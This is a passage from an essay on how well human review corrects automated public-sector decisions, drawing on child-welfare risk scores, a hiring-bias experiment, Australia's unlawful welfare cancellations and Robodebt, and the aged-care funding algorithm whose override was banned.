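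The most encouraging field evidence comes from child protection in another part of the Colorado government. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial in a large county where teams of about five social workers decide which reported families to investigate. For some families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 from a statistical model trained on past cases to predict whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. For the others, the team saw no score. Teams could ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

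The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit that can point to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is barely statistically significant by the usual test (p = 0.046). The county did not carry out more investigations. The teams seem to have chosen better which families to investigate at each level of risk, rather than simply sending investigators to families with high scores.

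Grimon and Mills have a plausible explanation. The model summarised a family's history but lacked an important piece of information, the new allegation, which the team heard read aloud before looking at the score. In the Los Angeles test, by contrast, a caseworker who did not know a rule had only a guess to weigh against a wrong suggestion.

Grimon and Mills also conclude that the teams with the score probably did better than the model would have done alone. This is less certain than the main result, because the law did not allow a trial arm in which the model decided, so they had to estimate what it would have done. Still, their study is good evidence that professional judgement can improve on a good prediction.

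### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, exposed officials to wrong advice about real children, which researchers can rarely do on purpose. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the county's child-welfare hotline, where call workers decide whether a report needs an investigation. From August 2016, the workers saw a statistical risk score from 1 to 20. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the displayed score was sometimes too high or too low. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared both versions with what the workers had done in 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool was introduced.

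If the model scored the risk of removal from home at 18 or more, the screen marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to turn it down. Even so, workers investigated only 66% of these cases. When the mark was a mistake, they investigated 57% and rejected the other 43%.

The pattern was clearer for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Of the families they visited, investigators opened a case for more than half in the first group and 15% in the second, so it is unlikely that the workers were just lucky.

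The 43% only approximates d, and the workers' other rejections do not give a value of f. Even the corrected score is a prediction, and a family with a high score may be the subject of a call unrelated to abuse. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that the county never expected its staff to follow the score every time.

The workers had two advantages that reviewers elsewhere may lack. They could open the original records, which still showed the correct history, and they had learned to judge calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired later would do as well. Reviewers can also correct many cases without noticing that the software is broken. A worker who hears an alarming call and sends an investigator has protected the child from a false low score, but may never learn that the score was false. The researchers think workers might have found the fault if the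 tool had displayed its inputs, although they might also have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped checking the records.

### Advice that discriminates

A reviewer can recognise some errors from a single file, such as a payslip that contradicts the tax record, but discrimination often becomes visible only across many files. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether professionals would counteract it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had done a paid task earlier, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done it well.

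One group chose applicants without AI. A second saw grades from a fair machine-learning model, which left out gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a discriminatory model, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had and warned the third group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. These disclosures made no difference to how closely participants followed the advice. Participants without AI slightly favoured women, while those with the discriminatory model favoured men and disadvantaged Italian applicants. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

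Blind obedience does not explain this result, because participants chose an applicant only about 55% of the time even when the model's output clearly favored that applicant. Most participants would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore see more aversion to the AI than automation bias, with people accepting advice when it suited their own preferences. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also found little sign of automation bias in their earlier Dutch studies, and Gaudeul and colleagues cite them among researchers who found selective reliance on AI.

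Reviewers can reject a lot of a model's advice and still pass on its bias. If the model slightly favours men in each of 1,000 close choices, every choice may look reasonable on its own, so a reviewer has nothing obvious to correct. In interviews and workshops after the experiment, participants said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the advice. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

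Explanations help people recognise a biased system but may not stop them from following poor recommendations. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, describes an experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which more people identified a biased algorithm after reading a simple explanation of how it worked. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine argues that the EU should require tests of human oversight. It reports an experiment by its writers in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation and several rounds of practice.

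Overrides can also do harm. Walter cites research in which judges often overruled algorithms in ways that disadvantaged defendants. According to a later study by Stevenson and Doleac, following the recommendations would have put considerably fewer people in prison without reducing public safety. If oversight were measured by how often judges disagreed with the algorithm, these overrides would have counted in its favour.

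### Finding the numbers in a working office

Public bodies often disclose that a person reviews a system's output, but not how well the review works. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a Dutch decision-support tool that automates legal rules. The official algorithm register describes it as support for caseworkers who have the final say, but the published assessment of its effects on fundamental rights gives no error rates. The study describes a hypothetical failure in which a check against government records uses outdated data and the caseworker misses the error, believing that a program that only applies the law cannot be wrong.

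In the United States, Michigan provides a count of errors, but this too doesn't measure how well human review worked. In 2013, the state introduced a system called MiDAS to identify fraudulent unemployment claims. Magesh and colleagues write that it led to false accusations against more than 20,000 claimants, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000. To judge what officials contributed, one would need to compare the share of wrong fraud findings among those the system made alone with the share among those in which an official took part. Even a large difference could mislead. If officials mostly saw cases with strong evidence of fraud, their findings would contain fewer errors even if they approved everything.

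An office can estimate e, d and f by having experienced staff decide some claims again from the original documents, without knowing the first result. Suppose caseworkers have reviewed 10,000 claims and overridden the system on 480. The experienced staff decide all 480 again and find that 300 overrides corrected an error and 180 created one. They also decide a random sample of 500 of the other 9,520 claims, where caseworkers accepted the system's output, and find 37 errors, or 7.4%. This suggests about 700 errors among all the accepted outputs.

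The software therefore made about 1,000 errors, of which caseworkers corrected 300, so e = 10% and d = 30%. The other 9,000 outputs were right, but caseworkers wrongly changed 180 of them, so f = 2%. With a sample of 500, d could fall between about 25% and 38% by chance alone, but even that range is far more useful than an override rate of 4.8%. An office that examined only the overrides would find that three in five were right but would not learn about the 700 errors its staff had accepted.

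This works for housing benefit because an agency can determine from documents what Brandt should receive. No document can show whether a child will come to harm, so an agency assessing that risk has to track what happens later, as Grimon and Mills did with hospital records, and it needs a control group for a fair comparison.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green concludes from the weak record of human review that policies requiring it are worse than useless. He thinks they let an agency adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid responsibility for the harm by pointing to the official who has the final say. Wilson and colleagues quote him as saying that such policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

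Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, rather than removing people and letting the algorithms run. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that its planned human review will work. The public would then have a democratic say, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

Reviewers sometimes do the job well. The call workers in Allegheny County made up for many wrong scores, and social workers in Colorado protected children better with a model than they had without it. These cases show that oversight doesn't always fail, but they don't undermine Green's request for evidence before adoption, because results vary so much between Los Angeles and Allegheny County that an agency can't assume its own reviewers will resemble the successful ones.

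The Parliament Magazine article also accepts that oversight works in some places and fails in many others. It proposes keeping the legal requirement for human oversight and adding compulsory tests of whether it works. This is close to the first half of Green's proposal. It would be easier to introduce because it needs no new democratic procedure for each algorithm, but the agency and its regulator would decide whether the algorithm should be used at all.

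Another objection to Green's test is that officials without AI also make many mistakes. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of SNAP denials in the United States are incorrect. If an agency had to prove that every reviewed tool was nearly free of error, it might keep a worse manual process. Green's test is more defensible if it requires the agency to improve on its present process, with the same staff and workload, rather than meet an ideal standard.

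Green's claim that oversight makes bad tools respectable is harder to test. An experiment on reviewers can't settle it, because it concerns why agencies adopt tools and how they defend them afterwards. The entry for Avola contains an assurance that the caseworker has the final say but no published error rates, which is what one would expect if Green were right. However, a single entry doesn't show that the assurance persuaded anyone to buy the tool.

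The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose Brandt's city wants at most 2% of its decisions to be wrong, its software gets 10% wrong, and its caseworkers overturn 2% of the correct awards. Those overrides alone would make 1.8% of all decisions wrong, so the caseworkers would have to catch 98% of the software's errors. Caseworkers in Los Angeles answered correctly on only 18.5% of the questions the chatbot got wrong, and Allegheny's workers rejected 43% of the mistaken scores. The city would do better to fix how the software handles back pay.

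## Halting a system that decides by itself and reversing its decisions

Ilse Brandt's city can't fix its handling of back pay overnight. If the software awards housing benefit by itself, it will repeat the error until someone stops it:

wrong decisions before a halt = decisions per day × error rate × (days to detect + days to stop)

Suppose the software decides 500 claims a day and, from the day a fault appears, gets a steady 2% of them wrong. If staff discover the fault after 30 days and need another 10 to stop the program, the city makes 500 × 2% × 40 = 400 wrong decisions. That total counts Brandt's award once, although she loses €200 every month until somebody corrects it.

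The city can work on any of these numbers:

| What the city changes | Calculation | Wrong decisions before the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 × 2% × (30 + 10) | 400 |
| A referral rule catches half the errors | 500 × 1% × (30 + 10) | 200 |
| The software decides only 50 claims a day at first | 50 × 2% × (30 + 10) | 40 |
| Staff find the fault in 10 days | 500 × 2% × (10 + 10) | 200 |
| An officer stops the software on the day staff find the fault | 500 × 2% × (30 + 0) | 300 |

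### Before a decision takes effect

The head of the benefits office has to limit which claims the software may decide. To do this, they need to know where the law requires judgement and which facts the software has no access to. Brandt's city could restrict the software to tenants with one employer and regular pay, but the software would treat her €1,500 as a regular wage and decide the claim anyway. A limit can also go out of date, for instance when a new law requires judgement in cases that used to follow a fixed rule. The program will not show this, so someone has to review the limit whenever the law or the data change.

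Referral rules catch only problems that somebody foresaw, and only if caseworkers have time for the referrals and can see why each claim was referred. Suppose the €100 threshold for conflicting incomes refers 100 claims a day. At 12 minutes each, these take 20 hours, which is almost three caseworkers' work. If the office has only one caseworker, a manager may raise the threshold to €600 to clear the queue, and no caseworker will then see Brandt's €500 difference.

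Software can also reject a case outright. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF) is a largely automated, rule-based system of penalties for job seekers who miss appointments or other duties. *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates Australian federal agencies, describes an automated check on reports that a job seeker missed a duty. Computers at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, compare the date with the person's record and reject the report if, for example, the person had an exemption that day. If staff enter the exemption later, the agency says it reverses any penalty.

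A delay between decision and effect gives the office and the claimant time to object, provided both are told in time what the decision is and when it takes effect. Most job seekers in the TCF have five business days to give a valid reason before a suspension begins. Payments stop at once for those in the Penalty Zone, who have a record of repeated failures. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 alleged failures in that zone and rejected 27% of them, about 4,900, after talking to the person. Some people had been ill, and others had gone to the wrong place or at the wrong time. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that the agencies review immediate suspension and ideally give these job seekers five days as well.

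The city could also hold each night's decisions as a batch and release them once an official has compared the totals with those of a normal night. A fault that refused everyone would stand out, but the one that affected Brandt would not, because if 10 claims in 500 each lose €200, the average award falls by only €4. A list of the awards that differ most from what the claimants' own figures imply would be more useful, and Brandt's award would be on it. When software is new, the city can limit batches to perhaps 50 claims a day and leave the rest to caseworkers. Batch release fails when the official approves every batch out of habit.

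### Finding a fault in finished decisions

Once decisions have taken effect, quality staff can check a random sample against the original documents. If the error rate is *e*, one case is correct with a probability of 1 − *e*, and the chance that a sample of *n* cases contains at least one error is:

1 − (1 − e)^n

At an error rate of 2%, a sample of 150 cases has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. Checking them at 12 minutes each takes 30 hours. If the city checks 15 cases a day, it needs 10 days, during which the software makes another 100 errors. Rarer faults need much larger samples, about 1,500 cases for the same chance if a fault affects 0.2% of claims.

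Sampling where errors are likely finds them faster. If one in five claims with conflicting incomes is wrong, checking 14 of those claims gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The office still needs to check some random cases, because a fault may lie where nobody expects it.

This assumes that the checker recognises every error in the sample. If they recognise only 30% of errors, the chance of finding one in 150 cases falls from 95% to 59%. If they share the software's mistaken assumption, the chance is zero, however large the sample. Once an error is found, someone still has to establish whether it was a one-off and report it to a person who can stop the program.

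With automatic suspension, the software stops issuing decisions when a count passes a preset threshold, and an official on call decides whether to restart it. Suppose the city normally refuses about 40 of its 500 claims a day. Chance alone would hardly ever push refusals to 60, so 60 would be a sensible threshold. It would not catch Brandt's case, because the software underpays her rather than refusing her claim. Complaints might reveal the fault, but if only one wronged claimant in ten complains, 10 wrong awards a day produce one extra complaint a day. The official also has to know how the season or a rule change affects the normal count. After a few false alarms, staff may raise the threshold or switch the control off.

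The Commonwealth Ombudsman asked how Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) monitored the outside organisations (providers) that supervise most job seekers. DEWR described an app with alerts for known risks, such as a sudden rise in the penalty points a provider gives out. Later in the investigation, it said the app was unfinished and would be gathering data by late 2025. DEWR also couldn't report the outcomes of complaints about providers for the two years to July 2024. The share of provider decisions that officials overturned would have been another useful signal, but the Ombudsman could not establish how DEWR used it.

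### Stopping the software while claims keep arriving

A manual halt requires a named official who may stop the software on reasonable suspicion. If only the head of the department can stop it, and waits for a final legal opinion, stopping it takes months instead of days. The official has to know which function is faulty, whether another function can cause the same harm, and which payments and letters are already on their way. Officials can stop a nightly program between runs, which is simpler than stopping an AI agent halfway through a chain of steps.

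Meanwhile, 500 people a day keep applying for housing benefit, so after 20 working days 10,000 claims are waiting. If a caseworker needs 30 minutes to decide a claim without the software, the city needs 34 full-time caseworkers just to keep up with new claims. A manager who knows this has a strong reason to leave a faulty program running.

The city should therefore arrange a fallback process before it needs one. It could continue last month's payment for existing tenants, make provisional payments to new ones and give caseworkers the urgent claims, such as those from people facing eviction. It could also return to an earlier version of the software if that version worked properly. If the fault affects only claims with conflicting income figures, the city can halt those and let the rest continue. Staff need to practise these steps, since some may never have calculated an award by hand.

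Whether a decision should take effect before a person checks it depends largely on who loses money if it is wrong. A tenant loses money from a wrong refusal or cut, and may miss the rent before an appeal succeeds. The city loses money from an award that is too high, at least at first. The city can therefore reasonably let awards go out automatically and hold refusals and cuts until a person confirms them. Brandt's result grants her €200 but denies another €200 that her own figures imply, so the city can pay her the first €200 on time and send the disputed part to a caseworker.

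This default has drawbacks. An overpayment becomes an adverse decision if the city later demands the money back, so the city should be slow to recover money that its own software overpaid. Some decisions that favour the applicant also put other people at risk, such as wrongly granting a childminder's licence, and for these it is safer to wait for a person's approval.

The effects of a halt also depend on whether the program pays or cancels benefits. Tenants lose money while a city halts a program that pays their benefits, unless the fallback works. Halting a program that cancels benefits lets job seekers keep their money, so the Australian cancellations should have been easy to stop.

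### Australia's unlawful cancellations

The TCF has operated since July 2018. Job seekers receive a demerit when they miss a duty without a valid reason. After five demerits in six months, Services Australia checks whether their duties are manageable, and if so, they enter the Penalty Zone. There, they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' payment for the second. After the third, their payment is cancelled, and they have to reapply and go four weeks without income support.

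Before a cancellation, an officer at Services Australia judged whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer recorded that they had none, the software cancelled the payment immediately. This matched the law until 8 April 2022, when an amendment changing "must" to "may" took effect. The government was no longer obliged to reduce or cancel the payment, and someone had to consider whether doing so was the right response, for example when a person had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon.

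Nobody took this extra step, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains. The officers decided only about the excuse, and the software went straight on to the cancellation. An officer was a necessary part of the process, but the cancellation itself was an autonomous decision. (Australia's aged care assessment also involves a person who cannot change the result.)

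DEWR had instructed the lawyers who drafted the amendment and believed it only described existing practice. Its policy team assumed the legal team knew how the automation worked, while the legal team assumed the policy team understood what the new wording implied. In April 2021, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet, but it raised no further concerns after the meeting. Both agencies were responsible for keeping the software consistent with the law, and both accepted that nothing had to change.

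Every one of these cancellations was unlawful, so by the sampling formula, checking a single file should have been enough to reveal the fault. Both agencies ran quality checks. DEWR mainly examined the content of decisions, and its software tests compared the program with its business rules. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could not be assured that the tests also compared it with the law. Services Australia looked for decisions with no basis in legislation, but it believed the automatic cancellations had one, so its checkers were unlikely to flag them. The checkers needed to test decisions against the amended law, and a larger sample wouldn't have helped without that.

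Outside lawyers noticed the fault in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. The Secretary, who heads the department, paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024. It had taken about 17 months to detect the fault and almost 10 more to pause the cancellations.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman did not decide whether DEWR should have paused the cancellations in September 2023, but found that DEWR knew enough to act once it had the draft advice. In his view, DEWR passed the risk to job seekers by continuing the cancellations.

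The Ombudsman's criticism of the delay seems fair. There were 985 cancellations over 818 days, or about 1.2 a day. At an even pace, roughly 350 followed the first warning and more than 100 followed the draft advice. A pause would have cost the government little. Compensation for these cancellations has averaged about A$1,450 a person, so if the legal concern had proved groundless, DEWR would have paid about A$1,700 a day that it could lawfully have withheld. The penalty would also have lost some of its deterrent effect for a few months.

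The halt was incomplete. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, another 45 people wrongly received automated cancellations after the pause. These were made under a separate section of the law, for people who fail to get back in touch within four weeks of being told to. DEWR paused cancellations under that section on 24 September 2024, but in February 2025 Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that their next failure could lead to cancellation. DEWR did not announce the pause at the time, and first briefed the Ombudsman's office on 27 November 2024. The pause appeared in published data the next day.

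In December 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman put the total at 985 cancellations affecting 964 people, and the timeline in the August 2025 report also gives 964 people. Of these people, 46% were First Nations, compared with 16% of those using the employment service, and 24% had at least one recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness. Press accounts disagree about how many people were affected. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*, a trade press article, gives 9,642, probably because the August report prints the mark for footnote 2 directly after the number 964.

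### Robodebt

Australia had already been slow to stop one harmful automated scheme, Robodebt, whose automated phase began in 2016. The scheme took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and treated differences from the income they had declared each fortnight as possible debts. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second appeared to earn A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had no work.

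Officers used to check such discrepancies before the government claimed a debt. Robodebt removed most of those checks and left recipients to disprove the debt, often with years-old payslips. The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, more than three years after the automated phase began. In July 2023, a royal commission concluded that removing "the human element" was a key factor in the harm, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. DEWR received the first warning about the cancellations two months after the commission's report.

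### Paying people back

An appeals officer can reverse a decision for a single claimant who objects. After a software fault, the office needs a team to find everyone affected, work out what the right decision would have been for each person, and identify what else the wrong one caused, such as a late-rent fee or a loan. Reversal works badly when the office makes people prove losses that the office caused.

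DEWR began contacting the 964 people in June 2025, almost a year after the pause. It chose to compensate only those who would have kept their payment if someone had exercised the discretion lawfully, and argued that the government's compensation scheme required it to assess each person's actual loss. Using its own records, it recommended compensation for 603 people. It invited the other 361 to send more information, and 54 did so. It then recommended compensation for 37 of those 54, and for another 11 people after checking its records again. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, DEWR had recommended 651 people for compensation by 1 December 2025, and 604 of them had received a total of A$872,963.80.

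The low response rate is a reason for caution about this method. DEWR asked people for more information and only 15% sent any, but more than two thirds of those who did were successful. People with the strongest cases may have been the most likely to reply, so the 307 who sent nothing might have done less well. Even so, some of them probably lost money they could have recovered.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the approach neither fair nor reasonable. People had to reconstruct their circumstances from up to three years earlier because of the agencies' error. The first letter didn't include the date of the cancellation or the reason for it, and the final letter didn't include the amount they would receive. Anyone with further losses, such as penalties for a missed bill, had to make a second claim. The Ombudsman thought DEWR should have asked about all losses, including stress, before deciding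 on an amount. DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it (*Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report*, 2025).

A standard payment to everyone affected would be quicker. In his first report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that the agencies plan for large-scale errors and consider remedies that don't go case by case. *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*, a notice from the Tasmanian welfare organisation TasCOSS, describes another Australian scheme, which pays up to A$600 to people whose past benefit debts may rest on an unlawful calculation. A cap like this is easy to budget for, but it would fall far short of four weeks of lost income support. For the TCF, it would have been better to repay the lost four weeks to everyone automatically and reserve individual claims for further losses. Some people who might lawfully have lost their payment would have gained,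 but the amounts are small enough to justify that for a quick remedy.

The government has since funded a second round. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) promises a simple application process and compensation for people who suffered a loss. Assessors will consider whether a person had already found a job, earned too much to qualify or was receiving another payment. In October 2026, DEWR began sending batches of invitations to the people most likely to be eligible, according to its records. Others can apply without an invitation. Claims can include non-financial loss.

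The second round could involve far more than 964 people. When discussing the four-week cancellations, the Commonwealth Ombudsman cites a Guardian article on an outside analysis that estimated more than 300,000 illegal cancellations. The Ombudsman did not confirm this estimate.

### Restarting the penalties

Repairs can introduce new faults. DEWR had found two software errors that kept people in the Penalty Zone too long and affected 1,165 job seekers. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, its fixes for those errors caused a third, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. An agency should therefore test a repaired system as thoroughly as a new one, first on old cases with known answers and then in small batches.

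The Ombudsman recommended that cancellations under the amended section stay paused until DEWR had corrected the errors and could ensure that future decisions would be lawful. AAP's *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline* (June 2026) reported that Simon Duggan, by then the department's Secretary, had explained the delay to a Senate committee. He said the work required substantial changes to software and procedures, and training for human decision-makers. The headline overstates the halt, since only some penalties had stopped and job seekers still had to meet their obligations.

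On 26 October 2026, DEWR restarted two parts of the framework. One suspends payments when people refuse work, and the other cancels payments when people do not get back in touch within four weeks, which is how the 45 extra cancellations occurred. The type of cancellation that affected the 964 people is still on hold. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan expects it to resume in the first quarter of 2027, once the department has the necessary safeguards in place, including human involvement and proper use of discretion where the law requires it.

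## A person in the process without power to change the result: aged care in Australia

In Australian aged care, the law itself stops officials from using their judgement. This differs from Australia's unlawful cancellation of job seekers' payments, where software skipped a judgement that the law required. Older people who need help at home can apply to Support at Home, a national programme that subsidises services such as cleaning, food preparation and gardening. An assessor interviews them and enters their answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One algorithm then calculates how much funding they get, and another calculates their priority in the queue. An official signs the decision but cannot change either result.

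The funding algorithm has a statistical part, although the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) describes it as rules-based in *Aged care single assessment system*. Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law mention regression equations, formulas that weigh several factors according to patterns in past data. Two people with the same answers should still get the same funding level, at least until the department changes the formula.

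### From the interview to the signature

Suppose an applicant named Joan Hartley is 82, lives alone and has a progressive nerve disease. An assessor asks what she can still do by herself and may also give her standard clinical tests, such as memory or mobility tests. Officials told a Senate hearing that an assessment can take up to three hours when someone has complex needs, as The Medical Republic reported in *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at Home decisions?* They also said that assessors do about 24% of assessments by phone.

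The funding algorithm starts with what Hartley can do, then accounts for how well her current help meets her needs, and finally adds "compounding factors" that make her situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities.

The assessor can also write notes in free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use them. Suppose the assessor writes that Hartley's daughter, who cooks for her every evening, will move to another city in March. This will not affect Hartley's funding or priority unless one of the set questions captures it. Julia Atkinson, a senior official in the department, told the senators that the notes were still useful because assessors use them to write a support plan. Senator David Pocock asked how important the notes could be if they had no bearing on the level of care or priority. Atkinson's point is fair, but a good plan can only help Hartley spend the funding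 she has.

An assessment delegate, the official with the legal power to decide, then approves the services and the funding level. When Pocock asked what the delegate was for, Atkinson answered that the delegate checked whether the assessor had filled in the tool properly. She said the decision was "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the data accurately represented the person being assessed.

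| Step | Who acts | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | The assessor | The answers and tests that go into the tool |
| Free-text notes | The assessor | The support plan, but not the funding or priority |
| Calculation | The software | |
| Signature | The delegate | Wrong answers, but not the calculated level or priority |
| Correction | The delegate, who must request it within 42 days | Errors in the assessment |
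| Review | The department, if Hartley asks within 28 days | The decision, as far as the rules allow |

If the assessor ticks the wrong box about Hartley's walking, the delegate can have it corrected. But if every answer is right and the formula still gives her too little, neither of them can change the result at this stage. In Baum and Laux's terms, the delegate is a gate, because no decision is issued without the delegate's signature, but the delegate can correct only what goes into the calculation.

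Most failed intervention points lack several things at once, such as time and information. Hartley's assessor may have spent three hours with her, and the IAT has an override button that prompts the user for a reason. The assessor lacks only the authority to use it to change her funding level.

### From trial to ban

The department began developing the IAT in 2020. In 2022, Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors used the tool on actors playing older people. A national trial in 2023 collected 22,002 real assessments. Atkinson told the Senate hearing that the override function was available during the trial period.

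Taylor Fry, a consultancy, reviewed the national trial's data for the department, mainly to see whether they were good enough for a system that would work alongside human funding decisions. In its report, included in the department's papers, it called it prudent to run such a system for a time before it affected anyone's funding. The review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker. The consultants also noticed that assessors had hardly used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. The trial therefore gave some support for an advisory system, but much less for one that nobody can override.

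According to The Medical Republic, the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. The ban took effect with the new Aged Care Act on 1 November 2025. Assessors may still override the outcome to recommend residential care or some short-term services (restorative, end-of-life and transition care). They may not move someone from one ongoing level of home support to another, and the department made no exception for First Nations people. The department told assessment organisations that it would monitor overrides and follow up any that broke the guidance, at first in a "supportive and educational" way.

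Senator Paul Scarr questioned the legal basis for the ban. The department relies on rule 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which sets the criteria for each funding level. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that this rule does not mention overrides and that he had found the ban in a user guide. He sits on the committee that examined the rules, and said nobody had suggested to it that such a ban would follow. The department's reading is plausible, because a rule that fixes the level for everyone who meets certain criteria excludes any other level, even if it does not mention overrides. But Scarr has a good point about scrutiny, since a member of parliament could have read the rule without realising that it removed the assessor's discretion.

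### What 24 changed decisions can tell us

Greg Pugh, Atkinson's superior, told the hearing that the department had registered about 800 requests for internal review since 1 November 2025. Of the 181 it had finalised, 24 (13%) had led to a different decision. This does not mean that the IAT is wrong in 13% of cases.

People who ask for a review are not a random sample. Someone who received too much funding is unlikely to complain, and someone with dementia may not manage a written request within 28 days. More than 600 requests were still open, and they may have been the harder ones. The 181 may also include requests that applicants withdrew.

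Later figures in Aged Care Guide show 92 decisions that reviewers affirmed, 132 that they varied or set aside, 215 requests that applicants withdrew and 102 without legal standing. Reviewers changed the decision in 24% of all these cases, and in 59% of those where they either affirmed or changed it. The 59% covers only people who asked for a review and continued with it until there was a result.

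Estimating an error rate also requires knowing how many people with a wrong result never asked for a review. Suppose delegates make 100,000 decisions and reviewers change 500. If everyone with a wrong result asked for a review and succeeded, the error rate would be 0.5%, but if only one in ten did, it would be 5%.

Reviewers probably have to apply the same criteria as the delegate. If so, they can correct a wrong answer about Hartley's walking, but they would have to uphold a level that the formula had calculated properly from the right answers, however poorly it suited her. The review figures would then leave out the cases for which assessors want an override. The department could not fill that gap, because it could not tell the senators how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's outcome.

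### The case for a fixed rule

The government had a good reason to distrust assessors' discretion. Pugh said that under the old system, people with similar clinical needs got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20–25% of the home care packages that assessors approved were at level four, the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%. Differences in age and health may explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it. A person who gets less help because of their postcode is also treated unjustly, and this is harder to see than a bad result on a screen.

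A fixed rule gives the same level to everyone with the same answers. The department can also correct a fault for everyone by changing the formula, without retraining every assessor. Because funding is limited, generous assessors in one region can lengthen the wait for people in another. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026.

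Pugh's other evidence is weaker. He said assessors had sometimes allocated more funding than people needed, and pointed to A$4 billion in unspent package funds. But people can also leave funding unspent because they can't find a provider. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, similarly attributed the government's own underspending of A$1.4 billion in the last financial year to providers' limited capacity.

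The value of consistency also depends on which facts the formula counts and how it weights them. If it gives too little weight to how fast a disease progresses, it will consistently underfund Hartley and everyone else with her condition. If one of two otherwise identical applicants is about to lose her daughter's help, but that fact appears only in the notes, the algorithm will treat them as "like cases".

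A fixed formula also doesn't remove differences between assessors, who still choose the tests and enter the answers. According to an expert critique in Aged Care Insite, the IAT contains 11 validated clinical tools, each with its own error rate, and these errors compound. If each tool independently gave a wrong result 5% of the time, the chance of at least one error would be 14% with three tools and 43% (1 − 0.95^11) with all 11. The 43% figure overstates the problem, because assessors use only the tools they need and many errors would not change the funding level. The critique's stronger objection is that no studies show how well the combined assessment predicts the services people go on to use and how they fare.

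### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on the IAT on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and that the law gave assessors no authority to replace its decisions, as EconoTimes reported in *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He recommended changing the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation without committing to act on it.

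Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Some coverage could give a different impression. Orange City Life, for example, reports that many of the outcomes were inappropriate. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one complaint from the report, in which a woman with a progressive neurological disease faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite considerable needs, but rightly adds that a single case is not a statistical evaluation. An override is justified if some results are wrong and there is no other quick way to correct them, even if errors are rare.

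The department defended the algorithm by citing the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the formula. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This is a serious weakness because removing the override was one of the main changes, and a trial in which assessors can correct a bad result does not show what happens when they can't.

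Anderson also called the IAT a "technological black box" because the public could not see how answers became results. In October 2025, an official had written in an internal email that the algorithm was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. Both can be true, because people who have the formula may be able to read it even if the public cannot see it. According to the same email, the rules set out the first two layers of the calculation but not the equations for the compounding factors. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026. Anderson welcomed this but thought it unclear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

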